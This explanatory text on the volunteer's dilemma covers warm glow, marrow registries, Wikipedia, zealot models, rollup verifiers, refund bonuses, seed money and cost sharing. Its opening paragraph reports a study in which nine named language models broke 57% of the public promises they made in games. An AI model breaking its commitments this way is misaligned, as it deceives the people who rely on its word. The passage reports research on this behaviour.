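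Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned public promises to nine language models without varying the stakes. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B. They broke 57% of their promises across six games. In the volunteer's dilemma, they broke between 35% and 41%, with no trend as groups grew from three players to ten.

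## Systems kept running by a small share of their users

The largest groups in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment always succeeded, because about a fifth of their members volunteered. Some real systems manage with a far smaller share. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) reports that in 2015 the English Wikipedia had about 30,000 active editors and about 500 million visitors a month, or roughly one editor for every 17,000 visitors. Anyone who writes about a popular topic there can be almost sure that somebody else would have done it, so the free-rider's argument applies to nearly all of these writers. Bergstrom and colleagues therefore looked for people who would rather do a job themselves than have someone else do it.

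### People who want to be the one who acts

The experiment took place at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with 180 participants. In each of 13 rounds, the computer put them into new groups of two to eight. Everyone in a group received $10 except one member, who received nothing. Any of the others could offer to give up $1 in some sessions or $4 in others. If at least one person offered, the member with nothing received $9 or $6, the same amount the volunteer had left. Only the first to offer paid, with ties settled at random.

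Participants had 30 seconds to volunteer. They could offer immediately, partway through, at the last moment, or not at all. Nobody learned whether others had offered, so the experiment recorded everyone's choice, not just the fastest person's. At the end, one randomly chosen round determined the real payments. In half of the versions, the experimenters then told the whole room who had paid.

The timing of an offer is informative because an early offer helped the unlucky member no more than a late one. It only made the person offering more likely to be the one who paid. Someone who merely wanted the unlucky member to get the money should therefore have waited until the last moment.

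To turn choices into motives, Bergstrom and colleagues used the idea of *warm glow*, the satisfaction a person gets from giving, apart from what the gift achieves. Let v be the value a participant puts on the unlucky member getting help, c the cost of paying, g the warm glow from being the one who pays, and s the satisfaction of having offered, even if someone else pays. The possible outcomes are then worth:

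- v + s + g − c to a participant who offers and pays
- v + s to one who offers while someone else pays
- v to one who stays quiet while someone else pays
- 0 if nobody offers

This gives three types of people:

- *Let-me-do-it* types would rather pay than have another volunteer pay, because g is greater than c.
- *Last-resort* types will pay if nobody else does but would rather somebody else did. For them, c is greater than g but less than v + s + g.
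- *No-not-me* types would rather leave the deed undone than pay for it, because c is greater than v + s + g.

People who offered to help at the first instant are classed as let-me-do-it types. The share of no-not-me types is the share of people who declined when only they could help. Subtracting that share from the share who waited until the end or never offered gives the share of last-resort types.

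| | $1, anonymous | $1, payer named | $4, anonymous | $4, payer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let-me-do-it | 22% | 36% | 15% | 19% |
| Last-resort | 38% | 29% | 33% | 23% |
| No-not-me | 21% | 17% | 40% | 42% |
| Offered at some other time | 19% | 18% | 12% | 16% |

(The paper prints 15% for last-resort types in the third column, but its other figures for that version leave 33%.)

A higher cost made fewer people eager to pay and roughly doubled the share who would not help at all. Naming the payer made far more people eager to pay $1 but had little effect at $4. The number of other possible donors did not detectably change how many people offered immediately.

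The 15% to 36% may overstate how many people wanted to pay. After each round, the experimenters asked volunteers to choose who should pay if there was a tie. More than three quarters of those who had offered at once chose themselves in three of the versions, but only about half did when paying cost $4 and the payer would be named. The rest may have felt that offering at once was right, even though they hoped somebody else would pay. The share of people who both offered at once and asked to pay was lower, at 17%, 30%, 12% and 9% in the four versions.

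In 1990, the economist James Andreoni added warm glow, the satisfaction people get from the act of giving, to the theory of public goods. In his model, a person's satisfaction depends on their own consumption, the total supply of the good and the size of their own contribution. If only the first two mattered, people would give less when others gave more, because a neighbour's dollar adds as much to the supply as their own. Because they also value their own contribution, they have some reason to give no matter how much others give.

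Warm glow can help even when it is too weak to make anyone a let-me-do-it type. If reporting a power cut costs 0.2 and gives the caller a glow worth 0.15, the net cost is 0.05. On a street of a hundred identical households, the chance that nobody calls then falls from about 20% to about 5%. Households still rely on one another to call, but they accept a much smaller risk that nobody will.

### When a small share is enough

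When one contributor is enough, Oliver and Marwell's sampling argument applies to let-me-do-it types. Even if only one person in a thousand is this type, a group of ten thousand will almost certainly include several, so everyone else can free-ride without putting the good at risk.

Suppose a group of a hundred needs fifty contributors and has twenty let-me-do-it types, so the other eighty members must supply thirty contributions. If all eighty are last-resort types who decide independently, with c = 0.2 and v = 1, each has at most about a 9% chance of being pivotal. In the symmetric equilibrium, none of them contributes, and the effort of the twenty let-me-do-it types is wasted because the group falls short of fifty.

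Bergstrom and colleagues expect volunteers to sustain an encyclopedia but not roads, sanitation or the police. Blood donation lies between these. About 8% of eligible Americans gave blood each year, and hospitals often ran short. Donating plasma takes much longer than giving blood, and paid donors provided more than 80% of the American supply.

For living kidney donation, the main obstacle is instead the burden of giving up a kidney. In 2014, about 100,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney transplant, and only about 5,400 received a kidney from a living donor. Prospective donors had little reason to leave the task to others, because they could be nearly certain that their kidney would go to someone who would otherwise have gone without.

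### The bone marrow registry

A transplant of blood-forming stem cells is often the best hope for people with leukaemia. The donor's immune system must be compatible with the patient's, and each brother or sister has a one-in-four chance of matching. Patients without a matching sibling depend on registries of people who have given a saliva sample and promised to donate to a stranger if asked.

Each patient needs one matching donor, so k = 1. The registry selects the donor, who alone bears the main burden. Doctors either draw marrow from the pelvis through a needle, under anaesthetic, or give the donor a drug and then filter stem cells from the blood. Both methods are uncomfortable, and soreness can last for weeks, but long-term harm is unlikely. This resembles a volunteer's dilemma among people who share an immune type, except that the players cannot see one another and do not know their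 own type when they join.

Bergstrom, Garratt and Sheehan-Connor (2008), in *One Chance in a Million*, used genetic data to calculate how often a registrant is the only match. If a fraction f of the population has a given type and R registrants are available, the chance that none of them has it is

(1 − f)^R

The American registry had about 2.9 million white registrants who could be expected to donate if called. Counting only them, the formula gives:

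| How common the type is | Average number of available registrants | Chance that there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 29 | almost zero |
| 1 in a million | 2.9 | 6% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3 | 75% |

About a fifth of white Americans have types that fewer than one person in a million shares. Types vary even more among African-Americans, who are also a smaller population. Bergstrom and colleagues' estimates for the registry in 2006 were:

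| | White | Asian-American | African-American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people who had joined | 2.7% | 6.5% | 2.4% |
| Registrants whom the registry would ever ask to donate | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Chance of being the only match, if asked | 8% | 30% | 78% |
| Patients without a match | 8% | 21% | 38% |

The third row is the chance of being pivotal. A white last-resort type has reason to promise a donation only if they value a patient getting a transplant at more than about twelve times the burden of donating, while for an African-American last-resort type the threshold is about 1.3 times. If this reasoning drove people to register, African-Americans should have joined at a much higher rate than white people, but the rates were almost the same. The comparison is only suggestive, since few people know these odds and recruiters may reach some communities more than others.

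In the Santa Barbara experiment, the 23 participants who had joined the registry were 14 percentage points more likely than others to volunteer at the first instant. This fits the view that many registrants want to be the one who saves a life, though in so small a sample the difference could be due to chance. Past blood donors were no more likely than others to volunteer immediately, but they were 10 points more likely to volunteer at the last moment. Bergstrom and colleagues suggest that blood shortages attract last-resort types, who give when they think supplies would otherwise run out.

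A registry can run well on such people and still be too small. Valuing a life saved at $6.5 million, Bergstrom and colleagues estimated that one more available white registrant would bring benefits worth $1,206 at a cost of $297, and one more African-American registrant $4,512 at a cost of $800. At the best size, the registry would have had 2.7 times as many white members as it did and almost ten times as many African-American members.

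Recruiting more registrants could be difficult, because each new one makes the others less likely to be needed. In the best registry, a registrant asked to donate would have about a 3% chance of being the only match if white and 19% if African-American. Last-resort types would therefore have less reason to join as the registry grew, while let-me-do-it types would have as much reason as before.

After those calculations, the number of registrants worldwide rose from about 11 million in 2008 to more than 20 million within a decade, which makes any one of them less likely to be a patient's only match. But doctors have moved to finer standards of matching, which makes a sole match more likely. According to a 2013 report that Bergstrom and colleagues cite, one new registrant in fifteen still added an immune type that no earlier registrant had.

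### Wikipedia and open-source software

One person is enough to start a Wikipedia article or correct an error, and that person gives up their time to do it. Unlike marrow registrants, editors can see what others have already done, so two of them seldom write the same article. The closest model is therefore the waiting game in which each player knows only their own burden. The player who finds the job least burdensome does it, and the job gets done sooner in a larger group.

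The work is still heavily concentrated. English Wikipedia had about 5 million articles in 2015, or roughly 170 for each of its 30,000 active editors. A few enthusiasts can write an encyclopedia over many years because articles accumulate and almost any of them is useful on its own. If the encyclopedia had been worthless until a tenth of its readers contributed, those editors would have achieved nothing.

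Bergstrom and colleagues infer that let-me-do-it types write most of the articles. That is plausible for popular topics, though an editor who enjoys the work too much to find it a burden would behave the same way. For obscure topics, an editor may also believe that nobody else will write the article, which is reason enough for a last-resort type to write it.

People may also contribute to open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, because they need it themselves. More than 12,000 programmers had contributed to the Linux operating system by 2014. Bergstrom and colleagues describe them as unpaid volunteers, but a programmer or company that needs a fault repaired may gain enough from the repair to justify the work, and sharing it afterwards takes little effort. Such users form what Olson called a privileged group, and they need no warm glow to contribute.

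When a program relies on one maintainer and that person stops, its users are back in a waiting game. Suppose that each week without a maintainer costs every user an hour of extra work, and that taking over would cost a successor anywhere from 0 to 80 hours, with every value equally likely. The formula for private costs gives an expected delay of about half a day if a thousand users are able to take over, but almost 11 weeks if only five are. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how quickly someone will take over, because most of them may not know how.

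Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that everyone notices at once that the job is vacant, as households notice a power cut. Users may not notice that a maintainer has quit, since silence can also mean that nothing needs fixing. Whoever takes over may also be accepting years of work, so avoiding a single week's inconvenience is a weak reason to volunteer.

### Dependable contributors and those who coast

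People who always contribute, whom modellers call *zealots*, may also change how everyone else behaves. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) examined populations in which pairs play various games and ordinary players can change their behaviour. In the two-player stag hunt, where both must contribute, ordinary players hardly ever cooperated until zealots made up about 15% of the population, but above that share they all did. The prisoner's dilemma and chicken showed no such jump, and in chicken ordinary players cooperated less as the number of zealots rose.

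*Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*) extended the question to larger groups. *Unwavering cooperators make group efforts easier to start but harder to sustain* (Dolan, 2026) describes the rules. Players are randomly placed in groups of a fixed size, and each contributes either one unit or nothing. If enough of them contribute, the total is multiplied by some factor and divided equally among all members, including free-riders. Otherwise, contributors lose what they put in. Ordinary players gradually switch to whichever choice pays better, and they cannot tell zealots from other contributors.

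Dong and colleagues found that a minority of zealots makes cooperation easier to start but lowers the level at which it settles. An example shows why. In a group of five that needs three contributors, each contributor gives 1, and successful contributions are multiplied by four and split equally. The third contributor gives up 1 and receives 12/5, a gain of 1.4. A fourth or fifth contributor loses 0.2, because giving 1 raises their own share by only 4/5. Anyone who contributes to a failed effort loses 1.

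On average, contributing then pays if between 41% and 82% of the whole population contributes. Below 41%, too many efforts fail, and above 82%, too many contributions are surplus. Zealots count towards these percentages, so ordinary players adjust around them:

| Zealots in the population | Tipping point among ordinary players | Stable level among ordinary players | Stable level in the whole population |
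|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 82% | 82% |
| 10% | 35% | 79% | 82% |
| 30% | 16% | 74% | 82% |
| 45% | none | 66% | 82% |

Having enough zealots rules out the outcome in which no ordinary player contributes, just as having one household that was sure to call did on the side street. But once the group is working, each extra zealot only replaces an ordinary player who would otherwise have contributed. In this example, the total contribution stays the same and ordinary players make a smaller share of it.

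Contributions can collapse if the zealots tire. Suppose that zealots make up 45% of the population and all stop contributing, though they remain members. Total contributions drop from 82% to 37%, which is below the tipping point, so the remaining contributors soon give up too. If zealots are only 30% of the population, contributions drop to 52% and then recover, because contributing is still worthwhile. A group that depends heavily on zealots can therefore have the same contribution rate as one that doesn't, until the zealots stop contributing.

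Dong and colleagues' results hold for infinitely large populations and mostly carry over to very large finite ones. In smaller populations, zealots either made little difference or increased cooperation. The results come from a model without human participants, and its players respond only to payoffs. Real people may free-ride less if they feel guilty about leaving the work to others, or they may follow a committed minority's example. Dolan mentions a 2018 experiment in which planted participants overturned a group's established name for something once they made up about a quarter of its members. But that experiment concerned a convention, and nobody could gain by leaving others to adopt the new name.

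### The verifier's dilemma

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share. Having all of them process every transaction is slow and expensive, so an *optimistic rollup* processes transactions elsewhere and posts only the results. The blockchain accepts each result unless somebody proves it wrong during a "challenge period". *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) put the market share of the two most popular optimistic rollups, Arbitrum and Optimism, at about 65% and 19%.

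One honest party who checks every result is enough to protect all users (k = 1), but that party pays for the computing. The checkers, called verifiers or validators, have little contact with each other through the blockchain during normal operation, so they cannot easily tell whether anyone else is checking. Each may free-ride on the others, as in any volunteer's dilemma.

Households in a power cut can see without any effort that the lights are off, but a verifier must do the work of checking before learning whether there is anything to report. If nobody cheats, a reward for catching cheats is never paid. Checking therefore seems pointless if everyone is honest, and also if others are already doing it. This is called the *verifier's dilemma*. If all verifiers stop checking for either reason, cheating becomes safe.

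In a simple game, an operator who posts false results gains nine times its deposit if nobody notices and loses the deposit if someone does. The operator does equally well by honesty or fraud when the chance that somebody checks is 90%. A verifier who catches a fraud receives 100 times the cost of a check, so a lone verifier breaks even on checking when 1% of results are false. In equilibrium, therefore, the operator cheats 1% of the time, the verifier checks 90% of the time, and one result in a thousand is an undetected fraud.

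With more verifiers, chance decides which of those who report a fraud gets the reward:

| Verifiers | Chance that a given verifier checks | Results that are false | Undetected frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 68% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 21% | 2.3% | 0.23% |
| 100 | 2% | 2.5% | 0.25% |

Extra verifiers make the system less safe here. Each can expect a smaller share of any reward, so fraud has to be more common before checking is worth the cost. *Proof of Diligence* (2024) mentions a related study of how many validators make failure least likely.

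A larger deposit can also let more fraud succeed. If the deposit rises ninefold to equal the gain from fraud, a 50% chance of a check is enough to deter the operator. A single verifier then checks only half the time, the operator still cheats on 1% of results, and half of those frauds succeed instead of a tenth. The outcome improves only if the reward rises too. Paying nine times the original reward would cut attempted fraud to about 0.11% of results.

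The example assumes that verifiers have no money in the rollup. Someone with a large balance there has a reason to check even without a reward, so they are the natural volunteer. The example's general conclusion agrees with *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022), which notes that rewards for finding errors do not by themselves make constant checking worthwhile. It recommends rewarding checking, or punishing inaction, whether or not there was an error to find.

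Arbitrum introduced "attention challenges" for this purpose, which threaten verifiers with a penalty if they do not check. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes a version in which the tests come at random and a wrong or late answer costs the validator money. A validator then has reason to stay alert if

chance of a test × penalty > cost of checking

If validators are tested on one result in a hundred, the penalty must be more than 100 times the cost of a check. This condition doesn't depend on how often fraud occurs or how many other validators there are. The test therefore turns a volunteer's dilemma into a separate decision for each validator and removes the temptation to rely on others. The drawback is that a hundred validators will all do work that one could have done.

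Truebit, a system for checking computations, occasionally forces participants to post false results so that verifiers earn rewards even when nobody is trying to cheat. If 2% of results contain a planted error and every verifier who finds it receives 100 times the cost of a check, verifiers earn on average twice what they spend on checking. If only one finder gets the reward, each verifier's expected earnings fall as more verifiers join.

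A verifier might also collect such a payment by copying someone else's answer, so Truebit's designers suggested choosing a pool of validators and requiring each to prove that it had done the work independently. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) proposes rewarding validators for their service and contrasts this with an earlier design that relies on penalties alone. Penalties cost users less, but they work only on validators who have put down a deposit, because a volunteer without one can leave.

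Zero-knowledge rollups avoid the dilemma by requiring the operator to attach a mathematical proof that each result is correct. This shifts the work from a volunteer to the operator, who has to do it every time, even when nobody would have cheated.

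## Refunds, rewards and shared costs

Arbitrum penalizes inattentive verifiers, which makes it more expensive to leave the work to others. A group can also change its members' payoffs by returning contributions when an effort fails, splitting the cost among everyone who acts, or paying people to act. Which of these helps depends on why people hold back. In a threshold game, people may fear that the effort will fail and waste their contribution, or they may hope that others will contribute enough without them.

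### Returning the money

A refund removes the fear but not the hope. Nobody can refund a telephone call, so suppose instead that the four households on the side street need money for a private repair. It goes ahead if at least two of them each pay 0.2 into a fund, and it is again worth 1 to each household:

| Two payments needed | No other household pays | Exactly one other pays | Two or three others pay |
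|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, without a refund | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pay, with a refund | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do not pay | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The refund changes only the first column. With it, a household should pay if

chance of being pivotal × v > c × chance that at least k − 1 others pay

Without the refund, the right-hand side is c, because a household loses its money whether or not the repair goes ahead. With the refund, it loses its money only if the repair goes ahead. When neighbours rarely pay, the repair is unlikely, but if the household pays and the repair does go ahead, its payment was almost certainly decisive. Paying is therefore worthwhile even for a very pessimistic household, as long as it sees some chance that a neighbour will pay. The tipping point disappears, and nobody paying is no longer a stable outcome.

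At a cost of 0.2, the side street gains little from refunds, because its better equilibrium already succeeded 91% of the time and still does. Refunds matter more where fear had stopped everyone. At a cost of 0.5, the only symmetric equilibrium without refunds was for nobody to contribute. With refunds, each household pays 44% of the time and the repair happens 60% of the time. At a cost of 0.2, the group of 23 that needs six contributors collapsed without refunds but succeeds 69% of the time with them.

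Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that every mixed equilibrium without refunds has a counterpart with refunds and more expected contributors. Refunds also preserve all the equilibria in which nobody randomises, and add some new ones, in all of which the fund falls short. If the repair needs three payments and only one household has paid, that household has no reason to withdraw, because its money will be refunded, and no neighbour can complete the fund alone. But no household would lose by switching either, so a slight hope that someone else will pay is enough to upset this outcome.

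In theory, refunds work even better if people can choose how much to give. Bagnoli and Lipman (1987), in *Provision of Public Goods*, imagined neighbours who each offer any sum towards a streetlight and get their money back if the offers fall short of its cost. Suppose the light costs 1 and three neighbours value it at 0.5 each. Offering a third each is an equilibrium, because anyone who offered less would lose a light worth 0.5 to save at most 0.33. Offering nothing is also an equilibrium, since none would pay for the light alone.

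Bagnoli and Lipman eliminate the second equilibrium by supposing that people occasionally make mistakes. A neighbour who thinks the other two might offer something by mistake has a reason to offer something too. This depends on which mistakes are most likely. If the others' most likely mistake is to offer 0.5, offering nothing is still best, because one mistake leaves the neighbour to pay 0.5 for a light worth 0.5, and two mistakes pay for the whole light. But an offer of 0.5 can never benefit the person who makes it, while a smaller one might. Once Bagnoli and Lipman exclude offers that can't benefit the person making them, even as mistakes, the neighbours buy the light in every remaining equilibrium if it is worth more to them in total than it costs.

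The proof assumes that all the neighbours know what the light is worth to each of them. It also doesn't determine how they will split the bill, so each still has a reason to hope for a small share. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reports that Bagnoli and McKee confirmed the prediction of efficient provision in a 1991 laboratory experiment.

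### Fear and greed, one at a time

To find out which motive matters more, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, removed them separately. Each member of a group of seven had $5 to keep or give. If at least three gave (five in other groups), all seven received $10. Under a money-back guarantee, givers recovered their $5 if the group fell short. Under a "fair share" rule, a member who had kept the $5 received only $5 more when the group succeeded, so everybody ended up with $10. John Ledyard's 1994 survey of public goods experiments gives the rates of giving, from which the chance of success follows if people decide independently:

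| | Gave, three needed | Gave, five needed | Implied success, three needed | Implied success, five needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 51% | 64% | 79% | 51% |
| Money-back guarantee | 61% | 65% | 91% | 53% |
| Fair share | 86% | 93% | almost 100% | 99% |

Dawes and colleagues concluded that the guarantee worked no better than the ordinary game, since the ten-point rise in the first column could be due to chance. They suggested that a guarantee undermines itself because a member who expects it to reassure the other six can keep the money and let them pay. The fair-share rule has the opposite effect, because a member who expects the group to succeed gains nothing by holding back. Under that rule, giving is worthwhile if each of the others is more than 34% likely to give when three are needed, or 66% when five are. The members' stated expectations only partly supported this explanation.

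The weak result may have a simpler explanation. In the ordinary game, the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to give, so in theory the guarantee should have raised giving from nothing to 34% or 65%. But more than half of the participants gave without any guarantee, so fear of losing a contribution may have held back fewer people than the theory assumes. Other laboratory studies that List and Lucking-Reiley summarise did find that refunds raise contributions, and one found a larger effect when the threshold was high.

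A fair-share rule is also much harder to apply outside a laboratory, because someone must have the power to take part of the benefit away from free-riders. This is hard to do with a public good, and in practice the rule usually amounts to a tax.

Unlike money, labour cannot be refunded. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, describes a town that must raise a dike to six feet before a river floods. The mayor asks everyone willing to help to meet at the town hall, and work begins only if enough people come. If too few come, they lose the time it took to get there instead of a day's work. Residents still have a reason to free-ride, because in Tabarrok's figures a resident ends up with 900 after helping to build the dike and 950 after staying at home while others build it.

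### Paying people when the plan fails

The mayor's offer is an *assurance contract*, a pledge that binds people only if enough others make it. Many crowdfunding campaigns work this way. Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract* adds a payment to everyone who pledged if the plan falls through. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), an essay by Tabarrok, gives the example of a good that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people:

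1. A sponsor asks each of the ten to sign a contract for $80.
2. If all ten sign, each pays $80 and the sponsor provides the good.
3. If anyone refuses, nobody pays, and the sponsor gives $5 to each person who signed.

One person's payoffs are then:

| All ten signatures needed | At least one other refuses | All nine others sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | $5 | $20 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Signing is the dominant strategy. A person who expects the plan to fail signs to collect the $5 bonus, and one who expects the others to sign does so because refusing would lose a gain of $20. An ordinary refund has no bonus, so a pessimist might not bother to sign. The bonus can be very small, and if everyone reasons correctly, the sponsor never has to pay it. A sponsor without rivals could charge almost $100, but Tabarrok expects competition to push the price down to $80.

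The argument depends on requiring all ten people to sign. Suppose the sponsor needs only nine, at $90 each. If the other nine sign, a person gains $10 by signing and $100 by refusing. In every equilibrium without randomising, nine people sign, but each person wants to be the one who doesn't. If the ten cannot settle who that is and all sign with the same probability, they each sign 74% of the time, and the plan succeeds only 21% of the time. The sponsor would lose about $21 on average, mostly in bonuses, so it would have no reason to offer the contract. Tabarrok notes that this problem disappears if the sponsor can exclude people who refuse, for example from a bridge, because they then gain nothing by leaving others to pay.

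If everyone must contribute, a single person who values the good at only $70 will refuse and the plan will fail. Ledyard describes a 1988 experiment by Banks, Plott and Porter in which any member could veto the group's proposed contributions and get their money back. Someone used the veto in 87% of periods, and the groups achieved 8% of the possible gains, compared with 32% in similar groups without a veto. The groups with a veto received no bonus when a plan failed, so the experiment tests unanimity more than Tabarrok's contract.

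A sponsor rarely knows what the good is worth to each person. If values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, Tabarrok finds that the most profitable contract requires about half the people to sign and succeeds about half the time. If a hundred people's values cluster tightly around 0.5, the sponsor does best to require all hundred signatures, on terms that anyone with a value above 0.24 will accept. Each person then has an over 99% chance of signing, and all hundred sign about 90% of the time. Tabarrok mistakenly gives the first figure as the contract's chance of success.

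Tabarrok also wrote that the sponsor's expected profit grows in proportion to the number of people. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, calculates that it grows only with the square root of that number, and Tabarrok's formula supports the post. If a hundred people value the good at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 1, the good is worth 50 to the group, but the most a sponsor can expect to collect, after bonuses and before paying for the good, is about 2. With 10,000 people, it is about 20 out of 5,000. The sponsor can charge people only for the chance that their signatures are pivotal, and this chance shrinks as the group grows. According to the post, such contracts could raise large sums only if a sponsor could identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

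The economist Robertas Zubrickas proposed a more flexible version in 2014. People give whatever they like, and if the total falls short, they get their money back with a bonus proportional to what they gave. Suppose the bonus is 10%, and ten people again need to raise $800 for a good worth $100 to each. While the fund is well short, anyone can earn a bigger bonus by offering more, so offers rise until they almost reach $800. A person who has offered $80 would then get $8 if the fund failed but gain $20 if it succeeded, so they would do better to add the last dollar. In this example, if the bonus is below 25%, the fund does not fail in any equilibrium where nobody randomises. Above 25%, people would rather collect the bonus than have the good. A 10% bonus also limits how unequal the shares can be, because nobody would pay more than about $91.

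Cato Unbound reports that Timothy Cason and Zubrickas found in a 2017 experiment that refund bonuses increased the provision of public goods. According to an abstract in *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers*, most crowdfunding campaigns fail because people will give only if others do, so they wait for each other. In an experiment on this problem, published in 2021, Cason, Zubrickas and Tabarrok found that bonuses could raise the rate of successful campaigns by half or more, and that bonuses for early contributors alone worked as well as bonuses for everybody.

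### Seed money

Another way to reassure donors is to reduce the amount they must raise. In Andreoni's 1998 theory, when a campaign has a threshold, it can be an equilibrium for nobody to give, because no single donor would cover the whole cost. A large gift announced at the start, known as *seed money*, can eliminate this equilibrium by leaving less to collect. Fund-raisers already believed in the practice, and one manual advised them to secure 40% to 50% of the goal before approaching the public.

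List and Lucking-Reiley tested seed money and refunds together in a real campaign for an environmental policy centre at the University of Central Florida. They wrote to 3,000 households with incomes above $70,000 and a record of giving to charity. They split the households into six groups of 500, asked each group to help buy a different $3,000 computer, and stated how much money the centre already had for it. They told three groups that the centre would refund donations if the group missed its target, and the other three that the centre would in that case spend the money on other things.

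| Seed money | Refund if short? | Still needed | Households that gave | Average gift | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | No | $2,700 | 3.4% | $11.88 | $202 |
| $300 | Yes | $2,700 | 4.0% | $18.95 | $379 |
| $1,000 | No | $2,000 | 6.6% | $24.39 | $805 |
| $1,000 | Yes | $2,000 | 6.2% | $27.84 | $863 |
| $2,000 | No | $1,000 | 8.4% | $35.36 | $1,485 |
| $2,000 | Yes | $1,000 | 8.0% | $44.38 | $1,775 |

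Raising the seed money from $300 to $2,000, which left the centre less to raise from households, more than doubled the number of donors and multiplied their total gifts by more than five. Only the groups with $2,000 in seed money reached their targets. But the extra $1,700 in seed money increased gifts by only about $1,300 to $1,400 per computer. This is a good return if a lead donor's money is available anyway, but a charity could not make money by borrowing the seed money.

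Andreoni's theory predicts the direction of this effect, but a simpler explanation does too. A large early gift may persuade people that somebody has looked into the project and thinks well of it. The letters could have given people this impression or reassured them that the remaining target was within reach, so the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The refund raised total gifts by 21%. Those who gave tended to give more, but there was no clear change in how many households gave, which is odd if fear of waste was keeping people away. One household offered the refund gave $250, while no other gift in the campaign exceeded $100. Without that gift, the increase would be 11%.

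### Splitting the cost

Painting a community centre is easier to share than a telephone call, because each person has less to paint if several turn up. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, analyse a single round of the dilemma in which all volunteers split a fixed cost equally.

Take two households, each of which volunteers with probability p. A volunteer pays c if the other stays quiet and c/2 if the other volunteers too, so volunteering is worth

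1 − c(1 − p) − (c/2)p = 1 − c + cp/2

Staying quiet is worth p, the chance that the other volunteers. The two are equal when

p = (1 − c)/(1 − c/2)

At c = 0.2, p is 0.89, compared with 0.80 when each volunteer pays in full. Sharing makes volunteering cheaper whenever the other household also volunteers, so each can be more confident of the other and still be willing to act. For larger groups, the condition is

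chance that exactly one member volunteers × v = c × chance that anyone does

| Households (n) | Volunteering, full cost | Volunteering, shared cost | Failure, full cost | Failure, shared cost | Average payoff, shared cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 89% | 4% | 1.2% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 33% | 46% | 13% | 4.4% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 16% | 25% | 17% | 5.7% | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 20% | 6.9% | 0.93 |

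Sharing the cost cuts the failure rate by about two thirds, but larger groups still fail more often. Their members are slightly better off than those of smaller groups, whereas when every volunteer pays the full cost, the average payoff is 0.80 for every group size. The results are the same if a lottery picks one volunteer to pay everything, unless people dislike risk. Weesie and Franzen show that risk-averse people volunteer less under a lottery than when they share the cost.

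They tested the model by sending a questionnaire to 850 students at the University of Berne, of whom 465 returned usable answers. The good was worth 100 points to each member of a group, the promised exchange rate was ten Swiss francs per 100 points, and the cost was 40 or 80 points. (In the end, for convenience, every student got ten francs.)

| Group size | Cost | Full cost: predicted | Full cost: observed | Shared cost: predicted | Shared cost: observed |
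|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 60% | 46% | 75% | 66% |
| 4 | 40 | 26% | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| 8 | 40 | 12% | 24% | 20% | 22% |
| 2 | 80 | 20% | 21% | 33% | 53% |
| 4 | 80 | 7% | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| 8 | 80 | 3% | 15% | 6% | 29% |

Sharing the cost raised volunteering in every row except the third. As in most experiments on the volunteer's dilemma, the students in larger groups volunteered more than the equilibrium predicts. Based on their answers, a group of eight sharing a cost of 80 would get the good 94% of the time, compared with the predicted 39%.

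Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, suppose that volunteers do more than divide a fixed bill. If k people volunteer, each pays c^k. At c = 0.2, a lone volunteer pays 0.2, but two pay only 0.04 each, so together they pay less than one would alone. The model may suit employees who report wrongdoing, since a company can retaliate against one person more easily than against twenty, or navies that each patrol the waters nearest home. Its equilibrium gives these failure rates:

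| Cost to a lone volunteer (c) | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.23% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| 0.3 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 23% | 25% |

Each person still volunteers less often in a larger group. But if c is low enough, the group becomes more likely to succeed, which does not happen in any version with identical players and equal sharing. Amir, Machowska and Tian describe this as a result about low costs. It depends at least as much on how steeply the cost falls as more people volunteer, because c determines both the cost of acting alone and the reduction from each extra volunteer. If volunteering alone costs 0.2 and each extra volunteer only halves everyone's cost, the chance of failure rises from 1.2% in a pair towards 4% in a very large group. Larger groups therefore do better only if extra volunteers reduce the danger or effort very sharply.

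### Rewards, penalties and who provides them

Olson's remedy for free-riding was the *selective incentive*, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person has contributed. For instance, a professional association may lobby for a whole profession but offer its journal and legal help only to members who pay their dues.

Suppose that a fund gives 0.18 to every household on the street of ten that reports a power cut, reducing the net cost of a call to 0.02. In the symmetric equilibrium, each household calls 35% of the time, which is the shared probability that gives the highest average payoff. The chance that nobody calls drops from 17% to 1.3%. The fund pays out an average of 0.63 per power cut. If the households split this equally, each household's average payoff after paying its share is 0.92, up from 0.80 without the fund.

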